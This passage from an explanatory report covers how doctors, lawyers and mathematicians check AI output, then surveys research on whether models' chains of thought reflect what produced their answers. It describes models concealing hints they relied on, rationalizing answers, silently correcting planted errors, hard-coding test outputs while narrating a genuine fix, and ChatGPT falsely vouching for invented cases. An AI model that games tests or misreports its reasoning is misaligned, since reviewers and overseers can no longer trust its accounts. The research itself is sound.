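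Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker standard than correctly reporting what determined the answer. The translator writes an argument for a conclusion another model has already reached, perhaps by a different route. This may not matter if a reader can check the whole argument, as Fok and Weld argued for single decisions. If the solver has left out the 0.85 and recommended the standard dose, the translator must still argue for that dose. The pharmacist's protection is that a wrong calculation should be easier to reject when it is written clearly.

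Both games need problems with known answers, which are plentiful in grade-school mathematics but not in a hospital. They are also played during training, so the person who later reads the solution takes no part. They are based on interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting a claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies that idea to people reviewing a model's answers and drops the assumption that both sides perform reliably. A person may misjudge even a check that has been spelled out for them, and an honest model may fail to adequately answer a fair question.

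## What doctors, lawyers and scientists catch and miss

Experts should be better than students at noticing what is missing from a chain of reasoning, because they know what belongs there. The trials that test this are limited because most gave doctors short written cases instead of patients, and many used models that newer ones now outperform.

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

In a trial between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) whenever they wished, along with their usual references. Half received the original recommendations. For the other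 half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three graders, who did not know which physicians had been offered flawed advice, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians offered the flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the errors was probably larger.

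Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that this may be the ordinary effect of wrong information and not automation bias. A mistaken note from a colleague would lower scores too, and no group in the trial received the same errors from a human source. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the 14 points may be the benefit of correct advice. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Warnings about AI might help if physicians trust machines too much, but if they are reasoning normally from false premises, they need a way to find out which premises are false.

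The same research group then tried a remedy that combined both ideas, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged across three models from different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

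The two cues appeared together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light is a plausible explanation because it pointed to particular cases, but it may work less well in a clinic. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so three other models were well placed to detect them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, the other models are more likely to be wrong too.

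Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestion was only a category, so the radiologists had no reasoning to check for errors.

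Text gives a reader more to check, but less experienced doctors may still miss much of what is wrong with it. *Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation* compared candidates for a specialist exam with examiners. Candidates marked deviations in 31.3% of the 67 AI answers they reviewed, while examiners marked them in 67.5% of the 249 they reviewed. The two groups reviewed different answers, and examiners may just be stricter. The gap was smaller for hallucinations (content the model made up), which candidates marked in 14.9% of answers and examiners in 22.9%, and this difference could be due to chance.

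### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Attaching sources to an answer should make errors easier to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if the passages look insufficient, and gives the best ones to a language model. The model answers from those passages and lists the ones it used. In the test with doctors, the model was Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers but that was much less capable than the best models of 2026.

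Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first on their own. Then they saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source contained enough information to support that answer, and could change their own answer. The relevant sentences in each source were highlighted, but its title was hidden so that a famous textbook would not sway the doctors. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

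Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven doctors improved and one got worse. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by copying all its answers than by reviewing them. By reviewing, they kept 31 right answers that copying would have lost. But they also failed to accept 61 corrections they needed, and six times a doctor abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given.

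In the 44 decisions where both the doctor and CORA were wrong, no doctor found the right answer on the second look. All 110 corrections followed correct advice from CORA. Second thoughts alone therefore probably contributed little to the gain, though the study had no group that answered twice without advice to test this directly.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians difficult cases to diagnose and let half of the physicians use GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Some of the gap between the model alone and the physicians using it may come from prompting, because the researchers had refined the prompt for the solo runs and the physicians wrote their own.

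In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctors' decisions closely followed their ratings of the sources. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92.0%) if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if at least one did. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, doctors adopted the correct answer in 76.9% of decisions if at least one source seemed to support it, compared with 34.0% if none did.

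The 92% is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because doctors also rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice in the same situation. When no source seemed supportive and only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 50 decisions and the doctor in 25. When a source did seem supportive, doctors gave up their own answer nearly as often when CORA was wrong (65%) as when it was right (77%). They seem to have accepted or rejected advice based on whether a source appeared to support it.

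The two groups are small, with 25 and 23 decisions. Their confidence intervals, 79–100% and 17–53%, are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size and cause of the effect are uncertain. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who had begun to doubt the first answer may have judged the source more favorably and then switched. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic.

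Sources that concern the right disease and drug but lack the fact that settles the question are probably the most deceptive. Suppose the model omits the 0.85 factor, calculates a clearance of 33 and cites the drug label for the threshold of 30. A pharmacist who opens the label will find the 30 and may stop checking, although the error is in the patient's clearance, which the label doesn't contain. Citations can also fail to support a statement. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes an older test in which the references did not support 30% of individual statements from GPT-4 with a search tool.

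### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether an AI's step-by-step reasoning helps specialists. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

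Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that the model's reasoning helped radiologists spot its mistakes. Radiologists accepted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a chain of thought. When wrong diagnoses came with only a few words of explanation, they accepted 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the explanation was correct. They also accepted right diagnoses about as often when the chain of thought contained an error (94.0%) as when it did not (90.8%), which is odd if they were checking the steps.

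Part of the advantage arose because the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the chain of thought brought no significant gain. But that comparison excludes the cases where AI help could have mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation still favoured the chain of thought. The ranked list was the most misleading format, and radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time.

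When experts see AI advice may matter as much as its format. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians did this too, especially when an explanation came first. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses and late ones barely helped. Both results can be true, because doctors who defer to the advice benefit when it is right.

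### Checking during an ordinary working day

Errors are much rarer in practice than in trials that plant them in half the cases. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 AI responses in African primary care, and evaluators found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of them (3.4%). One response misread "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. Others flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres, and a reviewer elsewhere could easily have missed the error.

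At that rate, a clinician meets one such error in about 29 responses. If each response takes two minutes to check, finding each error takes about an hour, assuming the clinician never misses one. Thorough checking can take much longer. In research by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-written summary, Clinical Trials Arena reported. Mendel's own error-detection system was part of the study.

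Clinicians check AI-drafted text selectively. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), a survey of healthcare professionals, respondents reported verifying 70% of this text on average, although most users had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors before checked more. The survey can't show whether they left text unchecked out of carelessness or because they were sensibly concentrating on the risky passages.

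A small audit is more encouraging. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one invention in 50 AI drafts, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false record. The audit also found six omissions, but the same physicians had left out the corresponding item in 21 of 36 notes they wrote by hand.

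People don't always examine the evidence in front of them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, recounts a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, even though the tracing was available to check, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. People defer more to outputs that are harder to corroborate, according to research that *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes.

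### The lawyer's duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied the profession's duty of competence to generative AI. In the association's view, how much independent checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

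In the best-known failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a filing that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The airline's lawyers exposed the problem when they couldn't find the cases.

Opposing lawyers do not always notice fabricated quotations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the writing and other AI tools to look for errors, but had not read the result before filing it. The court declined to award the other side its legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had also missed the fabrications. It also said that the responsible lawyer must personally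 read and verify every citation. Judges' chambers have missed errors too. In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI in drafting orders that were issued with errors.

A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read it, whereas a database search exposes an invented case in seconds. Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses, depending on the tool. Their hallucination count included answers that cited a real source for something it did not establish, the kind of citation that misled the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study.

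In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj argued that lawyers will often spend the time AI saves them on checking its output, which leaves little net value. Under the standard in *Noland*, a lawyer must read every cited case, so a tool that invents one citation in a thousand requires as much reading as one that invents one in ten. But careful lawyers have always read the cases they cite, and AI can still save them time on finding cases and drafting. How much time it saves overall depends on the task. A lawyer can check a rewritten letter to a client by reading it once, but a survey of how 50 courts have treated a question may take as long to check as to write.

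Most experiments in law have not measured how often lawyers catch planted errors. In a randomized trial, Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic assignments and found that AI made the students considerably more productive on most of the assignments. One of the two AI tools also introduced more invented material into their work. The trial measured the finished work and the time it took, so it gives no catch rate for practising lawyers to compare with the rates for doctors.

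### What it costs to referee a proof or a calculation

A mathematical proof can fail at any line, so a referee cannot check a sample and extrapolate. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on extensive computer calculations, and the *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to check it. After about four years they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. A long AI-written proof puts the same burden on its readers and takes far less work to produce.

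Even short proofs take several experts to check. When OpenAI tested a model on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, three former medalists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. Those problems had known solutions, but a referee of a new AI-written result has no solution to compare it with. The referee also lacks the usual hints about where to look for errors, such as the author's record or an awkward passage where a human writer was plainly unsure. Where a machine-checked proof exists, it can replace much of this work.

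Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval*, from October 2026, used 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. If a physicist can check such an answer only by redoing the calculation, verifying an answer that cost $3 to produce may take a day.

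### When the expert's answer is wrong

In *TheoPhysEval*, the graders at first marked several of the model's answers wrong, but those answers turned out to be right and the errors were in the human solutions.

Errors in answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 6% of questions and a model on 2%, and the errors are independent. The model and the key will disagree on nearly 8% of questions, and the model will be right in about three-quarters of those cases. A grader who trusts the key will score the model at about 92%, although its true accuracy is 98%. Reviewing the disagreements fixes most of this, but it misses questions where the key and the model share a mistake, because reviewers have no reason to recheck them.

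The medical trials also depend on answer keys. Chanda and colleagues reason that when CORA was wrong, no source could have supported its answer. That holds only if the exam's answer key was correct and up to date. If the key was outdated and a guideline passage supported CORA's answer, a doctor who switched to that answer was following the evidence, but the study would still count the switch as harmful. Only 23 decisions fall in that category, so a few faulty questions would change the figure noticeably.

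Where no answer key exists, researchers often use expert ratings, but experts may not agree. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026) had four nephrologists score four models from 2025 on nine kidney cases. The nephrologists gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine reasoning steps, from summarizing the patient's problem to planning for a sudden change. Their combined scores had a reliability of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. By the standard formula, one nephrologist's scores would have a reliability of about 0.12, and reaching 0.8 would take nearly thirty nephrologists.

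Those figures probably make the nephrologists look worse than they are, because most answers scored near the top of the scale, leaving few real differences to agree about. Preparation also helps. Goh and colleagues' graders, who had refined their scoring rules on pilot cases, reached a weighted kappa of 0.66. Still, one specialist's opinion is weak evidence of the quality of a model's reasoning on a hard case.

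Good reasoning also doesn't have to resemble an expert's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) compared models with professional fact-checkers on 84 false claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific study. They divided every explanation into arguments, one for each fallacy it identified in the claim. GPT-5 made 158 arguments in the cases where it correctly rejected the claim. Only 19.0% of them matched one of the expert's, but 81.6% were acceptable, meaning that they either matched or were grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to refute it. A grader who accepted only arguments that matched the expert's would have rejected about 99 acceptable ones.

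The 81.6% may be too high, since three AI models, including GPT-5 itself, judged relevance and sufficiency, and one of the researchers did the comparison with the studies. The approach is still sound, because it tests whether an argument is supported by its source and strong enough for its conclusion, and neither answer depends on who is asking.

If the pharmacist and the model disagree about the 80-year-old woman's kidney dose, they can be checked against the formula, the label and her record, and the pharmacist may turn out to have forgotten the formula's 0.85 factor. Four nephrologists who disagree about a treatment plan have no such documents to consult. They can give their reasons, and sometimes one of them will change the others' minds, but until they know how the patient does, their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can grade the model.

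## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

A pharmacist who finds no mistake in a model's dose calculation knows that the calculation supports the dose, but not whether the model used it to reach that dose. If the model reached the dose some other way, it may get the next patient's dose wrong and still show an equally tidy calculation.

### Two routes from question to answer

When a model writes its answer, its input contains both the question and the chain of thought. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes by which information can reach the answer. It can pass from the question through the chain to the answer, or it can go directly from the question to the answer, bypassing the chain. For the 80-year-old woman, a model using the first route compares the 28 it has written with the label's 30. A model using the second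 might base its answer on an old order for the standard dose, and the arithmetic would have no effect. A model can also use both routes.

Jia and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain *C*, given a question *P* and an answer *A*:

- Sufficiency: the uncertainty that remains about the answer given the chain, *H*(*A* | *C*), is low, so someone who reads only the chain can predict the answer.
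- Completeness: for someone who already has the chain, the question adds almost no information about the answer, or *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain of reasoning can be sufficient to reach an answer without being necessary for the model to produce it. For example, the written arithmetic may clearly support a reduced drug dose even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Only an experiment that alters the chain can detect this.

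Rewarding a model for correct final answers does not push it to produce those answers through its written reasoning. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. The update strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including a reasoning chain that had nothing to do with the success. In one of Jia and colleagues' tasks, each arithmetic question came with a number that "a Stanford professor guessed", and the guess was right three times in four. A model that copies the guess earns three-quarters of the reward without doing any arithmetic, and it earns the same reward if its chain never mentions the guess. In another task, a model could earn its reward for repairing code by hard-coding the outputs that the visible tests expected, while its chain described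 a genuine search for the bug.

Jia and colleagues' remedy changes how the model is updated but keeps the reward the same. In one version, the answer cannot draw directly on the question while the model is learning, so the training signal has to pass through the reasoning chain. This and similar changes made shortcuts easier to see in the chains of small models.

A hard problem can force a model to use its written reasoning even where the reward doesn't. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next piece of text, so when a problem needs more, the model has to store intermediate results in the chain. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that reasoning happens mainly in a model's hidden internal states and that the written chain is only a partial interface to them. But Wang makes an exception for tasks that require explicit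 intermediate steps, and for systems in which a separate program executes the steps. A dose calculation with four inputs is probably too short to force a strong model to write anything down.

### A consistent chain that the model ignores

Reading a chain, however carefully, can't show which route the model took. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, demonstrate this with very small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic modulo 97, where every result is the remainder after division by 97. Each example consisted of a question, one reasoning step and an answer:

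2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

(18 − 19 is −1, which is 96 modulo 97.)

Wang and colleagues use two definitions of faithfulness. The consistency-based one requires the written step and the answer to match the correct ones for every question. The intervention-based one requires the answer to follow from the written step even after someone has altered that step. If the researchers replace the 18 in the written step with 40, a model that works stepwise computes 40 − 19 and answers 21, while a model that skips the step goes back to the question and still answers 96.

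Without intervention, these two models write identical text. Both fully satisfy the consistency-based definition, and an expert who checked every line of every chain could not tell them apart.

Error-free training examples fit both strategies equally well, working stepwise or skipping the written steps. The models learned to work stepwise. Wang and colleagues think this is because training favours the simpler rule, and computing 18 − 19 takes one operation while the whole question takes two. They then corrupted some of the reasoning steps in the training data but kept the final answers correct. The models kept using their written steps up to a certain level of corruption. Above that level, they learned to skip the steps, and replacing the written step barely changed the answer.

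It makes sense for a model to skip the written steps if it has seen many wrong steps followed by right answers, because the question then predicts the answer better than the steps do. The text that large models learn from also contains solutions with a mistake in the middle and the right answer at the end. How many of these it would take to have the same effect on large models is unknown, since Wang and colleagues' standard model had only three layers.

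### Planting a hint

Most of the evidence on large models comes from planting a hint in the question and checking whether the chain mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts whose example questions always had the correct option in the same position. The models then often picked that position even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their chains justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answers, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

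Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated that test on 12 models whose developers have published the trained parameters. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. A judge, here the model Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the chain in each of those cases acknowledges that it relied on the hint.

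The judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate was 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 84.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate.

DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% doesn't show that models became more open in a year. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', the judging criteria were broader, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The method of judging matters a great deal. Young also tried a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models:

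| Hint | Cases where the answer moved | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

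Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge hints that apply social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, and most likely to acknowledge hints that involve rule-breaking. This ranking depends on the scoring method. The professor hint has the second-lowest acknowledgment rate when a judge scores the chains and the highest under a keyword search, probably because the search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the chain depended on the hint. A mention may be enough for a person checking the answer. For example, a pharmacist who reads "a specialist recommended the standard dose" in the chain can ask about that recommendation.

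Some of the apparent concealment may also be due to chance. Young compared one run with the hint and one without, and answers can vary between runs anyway. In another condition, Young only reordered the options, and answers moved to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. If chance changes are about that common, they would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row. The hint would have had no influence in those cases, so leaving it out of the chain would not be concealment. Barez and colleagues cite a similar warning from Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

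Models may be less likely to acknowledge helpful hints than harmful ones. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. In a hospital, a helpful hint might be a colleague's note in the record giving the correct dose. If the model followed the note without saying so, its dose would be right, but the pharmacist would mistake its calculation for independent confirmation of the note.

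### Cutting the chain short or putting an error in it

Hint tests show whether a chain leaves something out. To find out whether the steps in a chain affect the answer, researchers alter the chain. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the chains of Claude models short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the chains much more for some tasks than for others.

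The location of the cut matters when a model's answer doesn't change. If someone cuts the kidney chain after "28 mL/min, which is below 30" and the model still recommends the reduced dose, only the later lines were unnecessary. If they cut it before the first number and the recommendation stays the same, the model probably didn't need the calculation.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests models by inserting errors into their reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote flawed but plausible reasoning for 7,186 problems, each piece leading to a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this reasoning at the start of a model's chain, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue. Another model then identified the "stance" of each part of the output, meaning the answer that part supports.

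Han and colleagues separate two properties. An output is stance-consistent if each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong there. The planted reasoning has causal influence if it changes the stance of the model's own reasoning or its final answer. With *o* for the normal output and *o′* for the output after the planted error, the model counts as faithful on a problem only if

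χ(*o*) = 1, χ(*o′*) = 1 and κ(*o*, *o′*) = 1,

where χ stands for stance consistency and κ for causal influence. They scored only problems on which the planted reasoning contradicted the model's original stance, since otherwise an unchanged answer would mean nothing.

Suppose the model originally recommended the reduced dose, and the planted text omits the factor for women, giving a result of 33, which points to the standard dose. If the model continues from this text and recommends the standard dose, it is faithful to the written reasoning, though its answer is wrong. The model might instead switch to 28 without comment and recommend the reduced dose. That answer is right, but the model is unfaithful because the answer doesn't follow from its text. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

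A third model might write that the 33 lacks the factor for women, correct it to 28 and recommend the reduced dose. A pharmacist would want this response, but it also fails under the published formula, because neither the new reasoning nor the answer differs from the original, so κ is 0. This flaw in the formula inflates the failure rate, but probably not by much, since Han and colleagues found that most failures came from inconsistency after the planted error, with missing influence a secondary cause.

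Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful by this standard. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73.3% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 27.5% and Magistral-Small in 26.1%. Faithfulness averaged 24.2% for writing code, 28.1% for mathematics and 70.2% for legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model has to repair an error to reach any sensible conclusion, and often does so without saying so, while in law it can build a defensible case from the flawed start. The high legal figure may therefore partly reflect models carrying an error through to their decision.

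GPT-OSS-120B ranked second of 12 in Young's hint test and second to last in this test. A model can readily mention a hint and still be bad at explaining why it abandoned a line of reasoning, so there is no single faithfulness rate that a hospital could look up before buying a model.

Han and colleagues also measured the effect of rewarding final answers. They compared two 7-billion-parameter models, already trained on example solutions, before and after reinforcement learning. The faithful share fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo 3. It was 58.7% for a MiMo version trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the drop may depend on combining the two kinds of training.

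Accuracy did not predict faithfulness once Han and colleagues controlled for differences between models and tasks. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, reached a similar result by another method. For each step, they compared the earlier steps that logically support it with those the model relied on when writing it. Mismatches were associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly and inconsistently with whether it was correct.

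### Changing a fact that the explanation calls decisive

If a model explains a diagnosis by the patient's age, changing the age should change the diagnosis, or at least make a change more likely. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure, and its results are the best counterevidence to the pessimistic findings above.

They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a described patient had heart disease, and collected each answer with the model's explanation. They then took a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. Five other models predicted how the first model would answer the new case, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

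(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, and the score is one third.

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one that another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The models therefore seem to have some access to what drives their answers, since a stronger model should be at least as good at writing an explanation that is only plausible. The result held when the predictors read reasoning chains instead of explanations written for users.

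The gains were modest in absolute terms, between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The cases were also short lists of features, much simpler than a medical record. In 5–15% of cases, the explanation was so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

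Such hidden bias was not the usual pattern. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation most, while changes in sex, race and age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly have difficulty describing how they weigh the features that matter.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a better guide to what produced its answer. *Counterfactual simulation training* rewards a model for reasoning chains that let a second model predict the first one's behaviour on altered questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model judged someone's conduct differently when the user had offered an opinion. Before the training, the model did not mention the opinion in its chain. Afterwards, it first argued for the answer it would have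 given on its own, then wrote that it was deferring to the user. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that rewarding chains for being informative about the model's own output also made them more relevant to the final answer.

### Four requirements for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues sort the failures by four requirements. Causal relevance means that each step affects the answer. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. Causal dependence means that the conclusion comes from the reasoning and not from a source outside it. Completeness means that the chain includes every factor critical to the answer, though it need not list every internal computation. Soundness means that the steps meet the field's standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or legal rules.

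In the kidney calculation, changing the 28 to 45 should change the dose (relevance). The model should not have taken the dose from an old order and worked backwards to a calculation that fits (dependence). If the old order did influence the dose, the chain should mention it (completeness). The formula should include the 0.85 (soundness).

Soundness fits poorly with the other three requirements for faithfulness. Barez and colleagues write that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary. A chain can faithfully report a faulty calculation, so soundness is better treated as a separate quality of the argument.

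The classification also helps readers decide how much of a chain to discard. In Barez and colleagues' scheme, a chain that rationalizes a hinted answer is actively misleading, because it describes a decision process that did not take place. A silent correction leaves a correct answer with an unreliable account of how the model got there. In their example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 in the next line. A reader can find such a slip without access to the model.

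The mildest failure is an explanation that omits a shortcut the model used. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as taught at school. This description left out part of the process, but anyone could use it to confirm that the sum is 95.

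People who build medical systems often assume that a model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer, which is more than this evidence allows. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the central claims relied on this assumption.

### Checking an argument without knowing where it came from

The 36 + 59 example suggests a more radical reply, that faithfulness doesn't matter. Readers of a published proof don't need to know how the mathematician found it. Fok and Weld take this view about single decisions, and it underlies Bowers and Ludäscher's distinction between discovering an answer and justifying it.

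When every premise is on the page for the reader to check, the reasoning can support the answer even if it didn't produce it. For example, the certificate showing that 474,397,531 is prime would be just as good if the model had guessed from a hint that the number was prime.

Most professional arguments are weaker because further evidence can overturn them, so it matters how the model chose its evidence. Suppose the woman's record contains two creatinine results, 1.3 from last month and 1.5 from this morning. An old order for the standard dose influences the model, and it writes a calculation that supports that dose. With 1.3, the full formula gives 33, which is above the label's 30. The formula and arithmetic are right, and the 1.3 is in the record, so a pharmacist who checks each line will approve a dose that this morning's result rules out.

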